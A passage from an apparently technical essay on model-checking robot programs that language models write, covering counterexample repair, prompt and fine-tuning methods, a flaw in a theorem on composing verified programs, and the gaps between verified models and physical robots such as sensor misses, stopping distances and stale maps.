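The verdicts for the indoor robot are harder to explain. It had to fetch a backpack from a lounge under the rule G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask), which forbids asking unless a person and the backpack are both present. The checker refuted the first program, which doesn't look for the backpack again before asking the next person, and proved the second. But both should have failed, because in the published environment model the backpack can vanish just as the robot asks.

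The software must have used another assumption. Below are some candidates and the verdicts each would give. The two delivery loops stand in for the two right-turn programs, which got the same verdicts.

| When readings can change | First backpack program | Second backpack program | Faulty loop | Repaired loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, as published | refuted | refuted | refuted | proved |
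| At every step, but a look and its command share one step | refuted | proved | refuted | refuted |
| Only when the program looks again | proved | proved | refuted | proved |
| Only after a command | refuted | proved | refuted | proved |
| *Verdicts to explain* | refuted | proved | refuted | proved |

Putting the look and the command in one step explains the backpack results but makes the repaired loop break the driving rule. The loop then has a step with a person and a stop command, followed directly by a step with nobody and a drive command, which the next-step rule forbids. If a reading instead lasts until the program looks again, the backpack counts as present after someone has taken it, and the checker misses the fault it reportedly found. The only one of these candidates that fits all four verdicts lets readings change after each command but keeps them fixed between a look and the command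 that follows.

Yang and colleagues may have used different models for the two robots. Either way, the proof for the second backpack program seems to assume that nobody takes the backpack between the robot's look and its question. That assumption is harmless here, since the worst outcome is that someone in a lounge is confused, but the same assumption about pedestrians would matter much more.

A next-step rule avoids the hidden assumption. G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → X ¬ask) forbids asking right after a step at which the person or the backpack was missing. A program can satisfy this rule in the published model, but it has to test both readings in a single `if`. With two tests in a row, the person could leave while the program looks for the backpack.

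### Repair by counterexample

When a program fails the check, the counterexample shows exactly how. In Yang and colleagues' method, the checker sends the counterexample to the user, who can then add worked examples to the prompt. Other systems, including VeBot, repair the program automatically, without the user. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that feeds errors from the compiler of a special robot language back to the language model until the program passes.

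A language model may repair only the run it was shown. Given the counterexample person, stop, drive, it might write this:

```
while True:
    if person_ahead():
        stop()
        if person_ahead():
            stop()
    drive()
```

That run can no longer happen. But if the person stays through both looks and the second stop, the robot drives at them on step 5. Adding a third look would move the fault to step 7. The checker will find the fault in every version of this patch, as long as it searches all runs again instead of just replaying the old counterexample. The `else` in the repaired loop removes all these runs at once.

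Sometimes a failed check means the precondition needs repair, not the program. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a helper function reads four bytes from memory without checking that they are there. BMC-Agent first proposes a weak precondition, that the address is not empty, and the checker finds a failing run with fewer than four readable bytes. None of the function's known callers can produce that run, because they all check the length first. After confirming this, the system strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, without changing the code. The checker then proves the function safe under that precondition, although an outside caller could still pass it too few bytes.

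The robot equivalent is to add an assumption to the environment model. This can be correct, for example when the counterexample has one person in two rooms at once. But anyone who adds an assumption after each failure will eventually make the faulty delivery loop pass verification, by assuming that people leave as soon as the robot stops. BMC-Agent tests each new precondition against the code that calls the function. Nobody can test an assumption about pedestrians that way, so a person should approve it.

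### Repairing the prompt

Fixing programs one at a time does nothing for the next request. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, use the checker to improve the prompt instead:

1. GPT-4o receives a driving task and writes a plan as an automaton in NuSMV's input language.
2. NuSMV checks the plan against a set of rules. The loss is the share of rules that the plan breaks, so 3 broken rules out of 15 give a loss of 0.2.
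3. A language model reads the result and criticises the prompt in words.
4. Another language model call rewrites the prompt accordingly, and the cycle starts again.

They ran ten rounds with 20 samples each. On test tasks, the average share of rules satisfied rose from 0.317 to 0.860. Fine-tuning reached 0.978, and hand-written examples in the prompt reached 0.800. Listing the rules in the prompt gave 0.013, which suggests that many of those plans were not valid NuSMV.

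The score of 0.860 is an average over rules, not the share of plans that were safe, so a plan that breaks one of three rules still scores 0.67. It is also unclear how many rules the score covers. The researchers describe 15, but the same 0.860 appears in their results for three rules. With ten rules the score was 0.710, which means that plans broke about three rules each on average.

The rule in their demonstration on a real robot is G(pedestrian → F stop), which they paraphrase as "always stop after a pedestrian is observed". Any later stop satisfies this rule, even if the robot hits the pedestrian and stops a minute afterwards. Because the rule is a liveness property, proving it gives very little assurance of safety.

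The optimised prompt did carry over to other robots better than fine-tuning did. The researchers replaced only the propositions, the rules and the task, and tried 20 tasks on each robot:

| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

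These are small tests. The paper gives only one rule for the arm, so 0.85 against 0.75 is probably 17 tasks out of 20 against 15. As printed, that rule has an extra negation, so it requires the arm to grab something whenever it sees no red block. The gap on the indoor robot is more convincing, with about 35 of 40 rule checks passed against 25.

In LAD-VF, the language model writes the automaton, so no fixed translation links the automaton to code that runs on the robot. Li and colleagues cite a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was correct remained unresolved.

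### Training on programs that pass

The checker can also supply training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) ranked a model's outputs by how many rules they satisfied and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This is the fine-tuning method in the table above. In a simpler method from 2024, Yang and colleagues asked the language model for several programs per driving task, kept those that satisfied every rule, and trained the model to reproduce them. They used 100 samples, and training took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

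After training, the probability that a program obeys the rules rose by over 50 percent on new driving tasks, to nearly 100 percent. A single worked example in the prompt did equally well without training. On other robots, the average gain was 30 percent. Those tests used 20 programs per task and covered the indoor robot and a robot dog. One caption lists the indoor robot's backpack rule among the training rules, so only the dog was clearly new.

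It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers treat every program that passes as a correct answer, without checking whether it does its task. They trained on three rules: no velocity right after a pedestrian, no velocity right after a car, and no stop right after a stop sign with nobody around. A program that issues no commands passes all three, so a higher pass rate could mean that the model's programs check their surroundings before moving or just that they move less. The researchers don't report how often the fine-tuned model's programs completed their tasks. Li and colleagues mention a study of software agents in which blocking unsafe actions also blocked task completion, so it is worth testing whether that happened here.

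The results on the robot dog suggest that the model learned something general. The dog's rules use different names and commands. One, for example, allows the dog to signal only after seeing the target. But all of the rules forbid a command right after some reading, so a model that had just become less likely to issue commands would also do better on them.

The model learns mistakes in the rules just as readily. The third driving rule penalises a robot for stopping at a stop sign on an empty road, although traffic law generally requires it to stop. If a bad rule like this is used to check programs, someone will probably notice that it rejects good ones, but if it is used for training, the model stops writing those programs and there are no rejections to reveal the mistake.

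Counting broken rules also treats every rule as equally important. With 15 rules, driving at a pedestrian lowers the score by one fifteenth, and so does forgetting to signal. Training on that score would favor a program that drives at a pedestrian over one that breaks two trivial rules. Weighting the rules would help, and so would adding a rule that requires progress. Holding some rules back from training would also help, by showing whether the model's programs obey those too.

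Each program still needs to be checked before it runs. If 98% of a model's programs obey the rules and a robot gets 50 new programs a day, about one a day will break them. Training mainly reduces the number of rejected programs.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about much larger programs have recently become practical. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a joint project between Anthropic and Theorem on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs.

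EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test program, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Proofs on this scale used to take experts years.

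The proofs treat each program as single-threaded code for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and they use a model of Linux instead of the real system. Claude patched some libraries first, so those proofs apply to the patched versions, and it could not prove some targets. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the property.

Some of these limits may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used. The specification remains a problem, however easy the proofs become to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that verification driven entirely by a language model finds bugs very effectively but doesn't yet establish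 whether the code is correct.

Making proofs easier to produce would hardly help with the delivery loop, because a checker can go through its six states almost instantly. It could help more with the software behind the skills. A call to `go_to("ward")` relies on thousands of lines of mapping and navigation code, which pre-execution checks usually assume works correctly. A proof that this code never crashes would be useful, but most of it runs in several threads or processes at once, which the Anthropic proofs don't cover. Even with such a proof, a robot could still hit someone without any of its software crashing.

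## Whether verified programs stay safe when run one after another

Every check so far has covered a single program, but a long mission usually runs several in a row. Yang and colleagues, for example, had separate programs for driving the outdoor Jackal straight ahead, for turns and for U-turns, and ran them in sequence as one long drive. If verified programs stayed safe in every order, a checker would need to examine each only once. With ten programs, that would mean ten checks instead of one for each of the 100,000 possible five-program missions.

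Checking programs separately saves work when there are many missions. Checking one particular mission as a whole takes about as much computation as checking its parts, because the number of states in two programs run in sequence is the sum of the states in each. But a hospital robot may get its next errand while it is still out on the last one, and it helps not to have to check the whole sequence again.

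### The theorem and its premises

Yang and colleagues model a sequence by adding transitions from states of the first program to the starting states of the second. By their Theorem 4.1, the joined program satisfies a safety property if two premises hold:

1. Each program satisfies the property by itself.
2. The join creates no bad prefix (a finite run that has already broken the rule). More exactly, take any finite run that has not broken the rule, then add the step at which the first program hands over and the first step of the second program. The longer run must not break the rule either.

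The second premise is needed to rule out pairs of programs that break the delivery robot's rule where they join. For example, one program may end with `stop()` while a person is ahead, and the next may begin with `drive()`. The second program can pass verification by itself, because it has no earlier step at which a person could have been ahead. When it runs after the first, however, its opening `drive()` breaks the rule.

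A further proposition extends the theorem to any number of programs in any order. Yang and colleagues leave out the second premise in their summaries. They still claim in the abstract of their 2025 revision that any combination of verified programs is safe, and their training method now depends on this. They trained the language model to write only short, safe components, which took half as long as training it on full programs.

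### The ward and the kitchen

The theorem is false as stated, and the rule against entering the kitchen after the isolation ward, G(ward → G ¬kitchen), shows why. Suppose both rooms open onto the same corridor, and the robot has two programs that start there:

```
# Collect samples
go_to("ward")
go_to("corridor")

# Fetch a meal
go_to("kitchen")
go_to("corridor")
```

The first program never enters the kitchen and the second never enters the ward, so each obeys the rule by itself. The join is two consecutive steps in the corridor, which can't break the rule whatever happened before, because only entering the kitchen can break it. Both premises therefore hold, but the robot's full run is corridor, ward, corridor, corridor, kitchen, and the fifth step breaks the rule because the robot has already been in the ward.

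The proof's last inference is invalid. The proof divides the joined run into the first program's part, the two steps at the join, and the rest of the second program. Premise 1 implies that the first part contains no bad prefix, and premise 2 extends this to the join. Yang and colleagues then argue that the rest contains no bad prefix because the second program is safe, and conclude that the whole run has none. But a bad prefix starts at the beginning of the whole run, and the one in this example starts in the first program and ends in the second. Because this robot has just been in the ward, the meal program's safety for a robot with no history does not guarantee that the whole run is safe.

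The same two programs are safe in the opposite order. A single program can also break the rule if it runs twice. For example, a daily round that visits the kitchen and then the ward passes the check, but on the second day the robot enters the kitchen after visiting the ward. The proposition about longer sequences requires a safe join only between different programs, so it doesn't cover a program followed by itself.

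### Rules that look at one or two steps

The theorem does hold for rules that only forbid certain single steps or certain pairs of consecutive steps. Every such pair in the joined run lies within one of the two programs or spans the join. Premise 1 excludes forbidden pairs within each program, and premise 2 excludes them at the join.

All seven of Yang and colleagues' specifications are of this kind, including the next-step driving rules for the Jackal, so the mistake doesn't undermine their composed drive. They show one run of that drive, and it obeyed the rule throughout.

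Two programs that each satisfy a safety rule can break it when run one after another, even if the rule spans only three steps. Suppose the rule forbids driving in either of the two steps after a person is ahead. The first program ends with `stop()` while a person is ahead. The second looks, finds the way clear and drives. Each program passes verification by itself, and joining them adds no drive command, but the robot drives two steps after the person was there, which the rule forbids.

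For the driving rules, the translation from code to automaton happens to prevent violations where one program ends and the next begins. It puts a blank state at the start of every program, and a person may be ahead in that state. A program that begins with `drive()` therefore fails even when checked alone, so if one program ends with a person ahead, a verified program that follows it cannot begin by driving.

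Premise 2 is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every unbroken run, including runs that the first program can't produce. Suppose the first program looks, finds nobody and ends with a drive command. Premise 2 also covers a run that ends with a person ahead, and adding the drive command to that run breaks the rule. The premise therefore fails even though the program is safe. Restricting the premise to runs of the first program fixes this without weakening the result for two-step rules.

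### Carrying the rule's memory across the join

For rules that depend on what the robot did earlier, the check has to pass that history from one program to the next. The observer, the small automaton that tracks the rule during a check, already records this history in its state. For the ward rule, the observer is "clear" until the robot enters the ward and "exposed" from then on. If the robot then enters the kitchen, the observer moves to "violated".

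The checker starts the observer in "clear", checks the first program, and records every state in which the observer can end. Then it checks the second program from each of those states, records the new end states, and so on. The sample program leaves the observer in "exposed". From there, the meal program leads to "violated", and the checker returns the full run through the ward and the kitchen as a counterexample. If no program in a sequence reaches "violated", the sequence obeys the rule, because the observer's state contains everything about the past that the rule depends on.

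This keeps most of the saving, because each program needs only one check per observer state. The results below use the more realistic rule G(ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected)), under which disinfection makes the robot clear again.

| Program | Starting clear | Starting exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect samples from the ward | passes, ends exposed | passes, ends exposed |
| Fetch a meal from the kitchen | passes, ends clear | fails |
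| Disinfect the robot | passes, ends clear | passes, ends clear |

These six checks are enough to determine whether any mission built from the three programs is safe, whatever its length. For example, running samples, then disinfection, then meal is safe, but swapping the first two makes the mission unsafe. With ten programs, 20 checks would cover the 100,000 missions.

The second program must be checked from every state in which the observer can end after the first. If the disinfection program gives up when the station is busy, the observer can end in either the clear or the exposed state. The meal program fails from the exposed state, so it may run only if the disinfection program reports success.

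Checking programs without their history can also reject safe sequences. Under the rule ¬kitchen W disinfected, which bans the kitchen until the robot has been disinfected, the meal program fails by itself but is safe after disinfection. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* gives an automaton for an errand that visits the kitchen and then the fridge. If one program visits the kitchen and the next visits the fridge, each would also fail when checked alone, even though running them in order completes the errand.

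*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of memory between the actions of a single plan. Its checker records the robot's location, the observer's state and the current action. With 100 locations, three observer states and five actions, there are at most 100 × 3 × 6 = 1,800 combinations. In one test, a region was off limits until the robot had visited a checkpoint, and the checker found a safe three-move route that visited the checkpoint first. Deleting the region from the map could not have expressed that rule. On 40 small maps, the checker's verdicts matched a complete list of the possible routes in all 160 comparisons, half of which used rules that depend on history.

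Das and colleagues also tested plans against the rules that RoboGuard wrote for them, and nine plans got a usable verdict. Two of those passed even though the shortest route led through a forbidden construction area that the plan did not name. Such unnamed rooms matter even more in a sequence, because a robot that cuts through the ward on its way to the laundry is still exposed, and the violation may come two errands later. The route also depends on where the previous program left the robot, so the check has to carry both the robot's location and the observer's state from one program to the next.

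### Preconditions and postconditions between programs

The table of verdicts is a simple case of a general method that goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. The contracts that deductive verifiers use for functions also work for whole programs. If program A turns any state that satisfies P into one that satisfies Q, and program B turns any state that satisfies Q into one that satisfies R, then A followed by B turns any state that satisfies P into one that satisfies R. For safety, each contract must also cover what happens while the program runs, since a robot could break a rule along the way and still end in a good state.

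The meal program's contract might read:

- Precondition: the robot is in the corridor and is not exposed.
- During the run: it never breaks the ward rule.
- Postcondition: the robot is in the corridor and is not exposed.

The sample program's postcondition, "in the corridor and exposed", doesn't imply the meal program's precondition, so the sequence fails verification without a search of any runs. An engineer can also replace one program without rechecking the others, as long as the new version meets the same contract.

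Contracts can describe quantities as well as rooms. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses such contracts for robots that have to pass through a doorway, turn and stop in a tight space. Each segment of the motion has an entry set, the states from which the segment is known to be safe, and an exit set, every state in which it can end. The exit set of one segment must lie entirely inside the entry set of the next.

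Suppose one program stops the robot within 15 cm of a mark, but the checker has verified the next program only for starts within 5 cm. The robot could stop outside that smaller area, so the sequence has no guarantee, even if the robot usually stops within 3 cm. An engineer can verify the second program again for the larger area or make the first program stop the robot more precisely. More precise stopping is harder to certify. With a limit of 15 seconds per task, Zheng and colleagues' planner certified 102 of 139 tasks when the robot had to stop within 15 cm of its goal, and 61 when it had to stop within 5 cm.

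Zheng and colleagues require the exit set to include not only the robot's position but also the controller's mode, queued commands and delays wherever these affect the motion. For example, a program might end right after it issues a drive command, with the robot still rolling. If the next program starts with a ten-second announcement and its precondition doesn't require the robot to be at rest, the robot may keep rolling during the announcement. The information about the surroundings must also still be valid when the next program runs, because someone may have left a trolley in the way since the last stop.

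### Learned skills in sequence

Contracts are hardest to write when the skills are neural networks trained on demonstrations, because nobody can tell by inspecting such a network which states it works from. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested such skills in simulated homes. They first tested each skill alone, from a clean starting point taken from a demonstration. The skill for picking things up succeeded in 28 of 29 trials (96.5%). When an agent then chained the same skills to carry out ten household tasks, three times each, the robot completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan.

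The two figures aren't directly comparable. A vision-language model judged the single skills, with human review, while one person scored the long tasks from video and gave no credit for valid alternative plans. Picking was also one of the better skills, whereas navigation, which the robot needs constantly, succeeded in 27 of 35 trials (77.1%).

Ordinary accumulation of errors explains part of the drop. The reference plans average about 12 steps. If the robot alternated between navigation and picking at those rates and stopped at the first failure, it would complete about 41% of a 12-step plan on average. The observed 19.5% is less than half of that, even though the agent could retry failed steps. The comparison is rough, but it supports Rui and colleagues' explanation that skills often fail because the previous skill left the robot or the objects in an unfamiliar position.

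Some of these failures come from a postcondition that is too weak for the next skill. In one round of ten tasks, the robot stopped too far from an object to reach it in 35 of 130 failed attempts. In an earlier version, navigation counted as finished once the robot reached the right area, and no task succeeded. When Rui and colleagues required the object to be within arm's reach, the robot went back and moved closer more often, and one task in ten succeeded. They propose deriving such a condition from whichever skill comes next, but have not tested this.

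Chaining sometimes lowers the success rate less than this. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reports a much shorter chain of three skills, with success rates of 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%, each measured after the previous skill had succeeded. The whole chain succeeded about 86% of the time, which is the product of those rates, and each skill did nearly as well in the chain as by itself.

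Tests of whole missions give little information about the joins between skills late in the mission. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a fridge task with about 15 steps and notes that a failure at any step leaves all later steps untested. If each step works 90% of the time, only about 23 of 100 test runs reach the last step. Improving the eighth step from 90% to 100% raises the task's success rate by only 2.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a small test. It is more efficient to test each join directly, by starting the second skill from states in which the first actually ended.

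Checking the transition from one program to the next while the robot runs also helps. Li and colleagues describe BATON, in which a verifier agent checks the camera view before each call to a learned skill and restores the scene if an earlier subtask has disturbed it. BATON had a 63.5% success rate on 26 long simulated tasks, compared with 23.1% for a system with the same learned policy and coding model. On a real arm, the rates were 47.5% and 27.5%. The verifier is an AI model, so its checks are not proofs, and Li and colleagues consider a checked contract for each learned skill an open problem.

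## Where the verified model and the physical robot differ

The repaired delivery loop passed its check. In no run of the model does it issue a drive command right after `person_ahead()` reports a person. On a real robot the same program can still hit someone, because the proof rests on five assumptions about the robot and the building:

- `person_ahead()` returns "true" whenever a person is ahead.
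- A robot that receives a stop command is standing still.
- A call such as `go_to("kitchen")` does nothing that matters to the rules except bring the robot to the kitchen.
- Calls run on time, messages arrive, and skills do what they should.
- The map matches the building.

Papers on verified plans sometimes state this limit. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a system that checks a robot plan while a language model is still writing it. The system's guarantee does not cover errors in formalising the task, anything missing from the verified model, or failures of perception or execution.

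### The detector and the person

The proposition "person ahead" stands for the return value of a function. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses a model checker's verdicts to improve reusable robot skills, gives the code for this function on the Jackal robot. The function returns whatever the object detector YOLO reports. A program can therefore satisfy a rule that uses this proposition at every step and still drive at a person the detector missed.

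Suppose the detector misses 2% of the people the robot meets, and the robot has 20 independent encounters a day. The chance of at least one miss that day is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over 100 encounters, it is 87%.

This calculation treats an encounter as a single check, but the repaired loop checks repeatedly, and one wrong "nobody" makes it drive. If each check has a 2% chance of missing a person and misses are independent, someone who stands in front of the robot for 30 checks faces about a 45% chance of a drive command. The program could wait for three clear checks in a row. Under the same assumption, any given three checks would all miss the person only 8 times in a million. But misses are rarely independent. A detector that misses a child crouching behind a trolley will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, because the picture has hardly changed.

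An engineer can include missed detections in the model by using two propositions, one for whether a person is actually there and one for whether the detector reports a person. If the model lets the detector fail at any look, every program that ever drives will break the rule. The model therefore needs a limit, such as "the detector never misses the same person three times in a row". The rule also has to be weakened to forbid driving only when someone has been ahead for the last three looks, because a person who arrives just before the last of three clear looks may be missed once. These changes add only a few states to the model. Most of the work is gathering evidence for the limit, which has to come from tests of the detector.

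Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM can use the 2% miss rate to calculate the probability of a violation. Zhan and colleagues decided against these tools for their household agents, partly because nobody has a usable probability model of what a language model will do next. The delivery loop is a finished program that doesn't depend on further language-model output, so the method could work there if the 2% is right for that corridor and the model includes any dependence between misses.

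Propositions about quantities can also be wrong. In VASO a language model writes the functions that compute these quantities, and one function for a drone's speed left out vertical motion. It computed the speed of a command to fly 0.8 m/s north, 0.6 m/s east and 0.5 m/s upwards as exactly 1.0 m/s, so the command met a 1 m/s limit although its true speed was 1.12 m/s. Yang and colleagues report that such errors were infrequent and changed the final safety score by less than 1%. That is a good result for a training signal, but a drone that flies with the wrong function can still exceed its speed limit.

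The altitude function in the same paper seems to contain another error. As printed, it adds up the drone's downward speed, so a drone that climbs 10 metres is given an altitude of −10 metres and can't break a 10-metre limit by climbing. The checker did report an altitude violation, so the software presumably used the opposite sign.

### From the stop command to a standstill

A step in LTL has no duration, and the driving rule covers only which command comes next. A robot that is still rolling after `stop()` obeys it. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when a person steps out, the software takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. It travels

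- 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before it begins to brake, and
- 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m while braking,

which makes about 1.6 m in all. If the person steps out closer than that and doesn't get away, the robot hits them without breaking its rule. The distance is sensitive to the details:

| Situation | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.58 m |
| Half the speed | 0.51 m |
| The robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the 0.3 s delay | 2.12 m |
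| The detector's latest picture is 0.5 s old | 2.33 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 2.70 m |
| Old picture and wet floor together | 3.45 m |

A ramp that drops one metre in 20 lengthens the stopping distance about as much as the wet floor does, since gravity cancels roughly half the braking. If `drive()` moves the robot for a full second before the program checks for people again, the delay can add up to 1.5 m to any of these distances when someone steps out just after a check. The robot in the first row needs 1.8 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.7 m in that time, so the two need to be about 4.3 m apart when the person comes into view.

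One of VASO's examples concerns this kind of overshoot. A drone that received one command per second had to stay below 10 metres, but its program told it to take off at 1 m/s for ten seconds. The program failed the check, and Yang and colleagues explain that the drone would keep climbing slightly until its next command. But reaching exactly 10 metres already breaks the rule, so the program would fail even without overshoot. The repair halved the speed and therefore the height. Under their printed altitude calculation, with its sign corrected, a take-off that ends at 9.9 metres would pass, although a real drone might then drift over the limit.

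To include motion, an engineer replaces the steps with equations for position and speed. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) does this for a robot that must reach each waypoint, a point on its path, within a given speed range. Unless the robot will already be within the upper limit, the controller may choose an acceleration a on a straight path only if

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − v_h²) / (2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint.

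Here v is the current speed, T the longest time between two decisions, v_h the upper speed limit at the waypoint, B the braking rate and ε a tolerance for imperfect steering. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before its next decision, and the third gives the distance it then needs to slow down. If the robot doesn't accelerate and the speed limit is close to zero, the formula is the delivery robot's sum plus ε.

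The proof that the robot keeps to its speed limits took 279 manual interactions with a proof assistant, and the proof that it can reach its waypoints took 589. Language models have made proofs much easier to produce since 2019, so both would very likely take less work now. But somebody still has to measure B and T on the physical robot, and the proofs assume perfect sensing.

The researchers also tested the equations against a simulated car, with a tolerance of one metre. The controller's choices rarely broke the proof's conditions, but the car's motion broke them more often because the simulator's physics was more complicated than the equations. No drive ended in a safety violation, but the full guarantee did not apply during those mismatches. A real robot on worn tyres would probably deviate from the equations more often than a simulated car.

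*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) shows that a model can also include bounded sensor and actuator errors, a limited field of view, and moving obstacles. One of its properties, passive friendly safety, accounts for how quickly a moving obstacle can react and brake. Under this property, the delivery robot would have to leave enough room for a person pushing a heavy trolley to stop.

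Every worst-case bound makes the robot more cautious. To stop within 1.6 m on a wet floor, the delivery robot would have to slow from 1.5 to 1.1 m/s. Allowing for position errors also reduces the space the robot can use. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026), on robot arms, enlarges every obstacle by the greatest distance the arm may stray from its planned path. If a trolley leaves a 1.3 m gap in a corridor, a delivery robot 0.6 m wide has 35 cm to spare on each side. The robot can pass if its position may be off by up to 10 cm, but if the error could reach 40 cm, the model treats the corridor as blocked.

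A robot that stops in time may still stop in the wrong place, such as a lift doorway. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a verified function that halts a nuclear inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. The paper notes that halting in a hazardous location may itself be unsafe, and that the guarantee applies mainly to the function's internal decisions.

### What one skill call leaves out

In the model, `go_to("kitchen")` is one action, but the navigation software may pick a route through a forbidden ward that the program never names.

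Including the robot's usual route in the model helps only when the robot takes that route. Suppose the route through the lobby is 40 m and the route through the ward is 55 m. The software normally chooses the lobby, so the program passes verification. But when someone parks a bed in the lobby, the software reroutes the robot through the ward. If this happens on 1% of trips and the robot makes 30 trips a day, it enters the ward about twice a week.

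A sound model has to allow every route the navigation software might take. This takes little computation, since with 50 rooms, a program with ten `go_to` calls has at most about 500 states instead of ten. But the checker will then reject every program whose destination can be reached through the ward, even if the robot would rarely go that way. The engineer can instead close the ward in the navigation software, but the proof then depends on that software.

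Zhan and colleagues measured something similar in SENTINEL. Their agent names a target position, and a route planner finds the shortest path to it. In 20 simulated bathroom tasks, the agent had to carry a lit candle to a surface such as a shelf while keeping it at least half a metre from anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 trajectories was both safe and successful. In the paper's example, the robot carries the flame past a towel because the route planner considers distance but not fire. The plan "pick up the candle, go to the shelf, put it down" doesn't include the route, so it doesn't show this hazard.

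The researchers added a rule that puts the candle out when something flammable comes into view. The rule fixed the example but still failed on most of the tasks, because some hazards were outside the camera's view and other safety rules were about collisions with doors and objects, not fire.

In another SENTINEL example, the agent picks up a wine bottle and opens an overhead cabinet. The plan looks harmless, but the agent hits something with the bottle in its hand. Opening the cabinet first might not help, since the open door could block the way to the bottle. To check whether either order is safe, a model would need the shapes and positions of the arm, the bottle and the door, which a list of actions doesn't include. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, lists impossible geometry and missing assumptions about contact among the flaws a plan can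 have and still pass formal verification.

### Late, lost and failed commands

A robot's software usually consists of several processes that exchange messages. If the camera process freezes, `person_ahead()` may keep returning the last answer it received. If that answer is "nobody", the robot keeps driving without knowing whether someone is now in its path. At 1.5 m/s, it covers 15 m in ten seconds.

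Commands can get lost too. If one message in 1,000 disappears and the robot needs to stop 200 times a day, the chance of losing at least one first stop command in a day is about 18%. The repaired loop repeats `stop()` for as long as it detects a person, so at five rounds a second, one lost command delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, or 0.3 m of travel. If a program sent a single stop command and then waited for the person to leave, the robot might keep rolling. Both programs satisfy the rule G(person → X ¬drive).

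The model can include a queue of messages in transit. A queue that holds up to three messages, each of one of three kinds, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible contents, so the delivery loop's six combined states become at most 240. Three such queues would multiply the states by 64,000. The engineer again needs a limit on lost messages, such as no more than two in a row, because no program can guarantee a stop if every message may be lost.

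Software that its designers have proved safe can still fail if the computer runs part of it too late. *SOTER* (2018) describes drone software that switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one near danger, with a proof that the drone then stays safe. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, the trusted controller took over and averted a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the trusted controller soon enough after the software had decided to switch. The researchers believe a real-time operating system, which is built to run tasks by a deadline, would prevent these crashes. Engineers would then have to establish the longest time each task can take on the robot's own computer when it is busiest.

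VASO verifies skills that run one after another, and Yang and colleagues note that it does not extend to skills that overlap. It therefore cannot verify a program that has the robot speak while it drives.

Failed skills are much easier to include in the model. If a door is locked, `go_to("charger")` may fail halfway or not return for ten minutes. If the program then calls `shut_down()` without checking the result, the robot may block a fire exit. An engineer can model each call as ending in success, failure or timeout. Ten successive calls then have 59,049 possible combinations of results, but a model checker needs only about 30 states to cover them if the program handles each result before making the next call. The check is worth running because many generated programs don't handle errors and will fail it.

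### A building that changes

Rules about places depend on a map. If a hospital has 40 rooms and each has a 1% chance of changing its use in any month, a map that isn't updated has a 70% chance of containing at least one mistake after three months. Most of these mistakes will be harmless, such as an office that has become a storeroom. But if the isolation ward moves to another floor, programs will still pass verification even though every rule about the ward now applies to the wrong rooms.

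A model can allow for unexpected objects, as the delivery loop's model does for people who appear at any moment, but it can't usefully allow for every mistake in the map. If any room might be the isolation ward, the robot can't go anywhere. A more practical approach is to tie each proof to one version of the map and check the stored programs again when the map changes. Rechecking 200 small programs at one second each takes less than four minutes. This approach works only if someone notices when the building changes and updates the map.

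### SENTINEL's three levels

Zhan and colleagues built SENTINEL to find out where household agents go wrong, and it checks safety at three levels:

1. Meaning. A language model translates safety rules from ordinary language into LTL, and software tests whether each formula is logically equivalent to one that experts prepared.
2. Plan. The language model writes a list of subgoals for a task, and a checker compares the list with the rules.
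3. Trajectory. The language model turns its plan into actions, and a simulator carries them out. The system merges several runs of a task into a tree and checks that every branch obeys the rules.

The third level covers only the runs in the tree, so the researchers describe it as a way to detect violations and claim no guarantee. These are the results for the six models they tested at all three levels:

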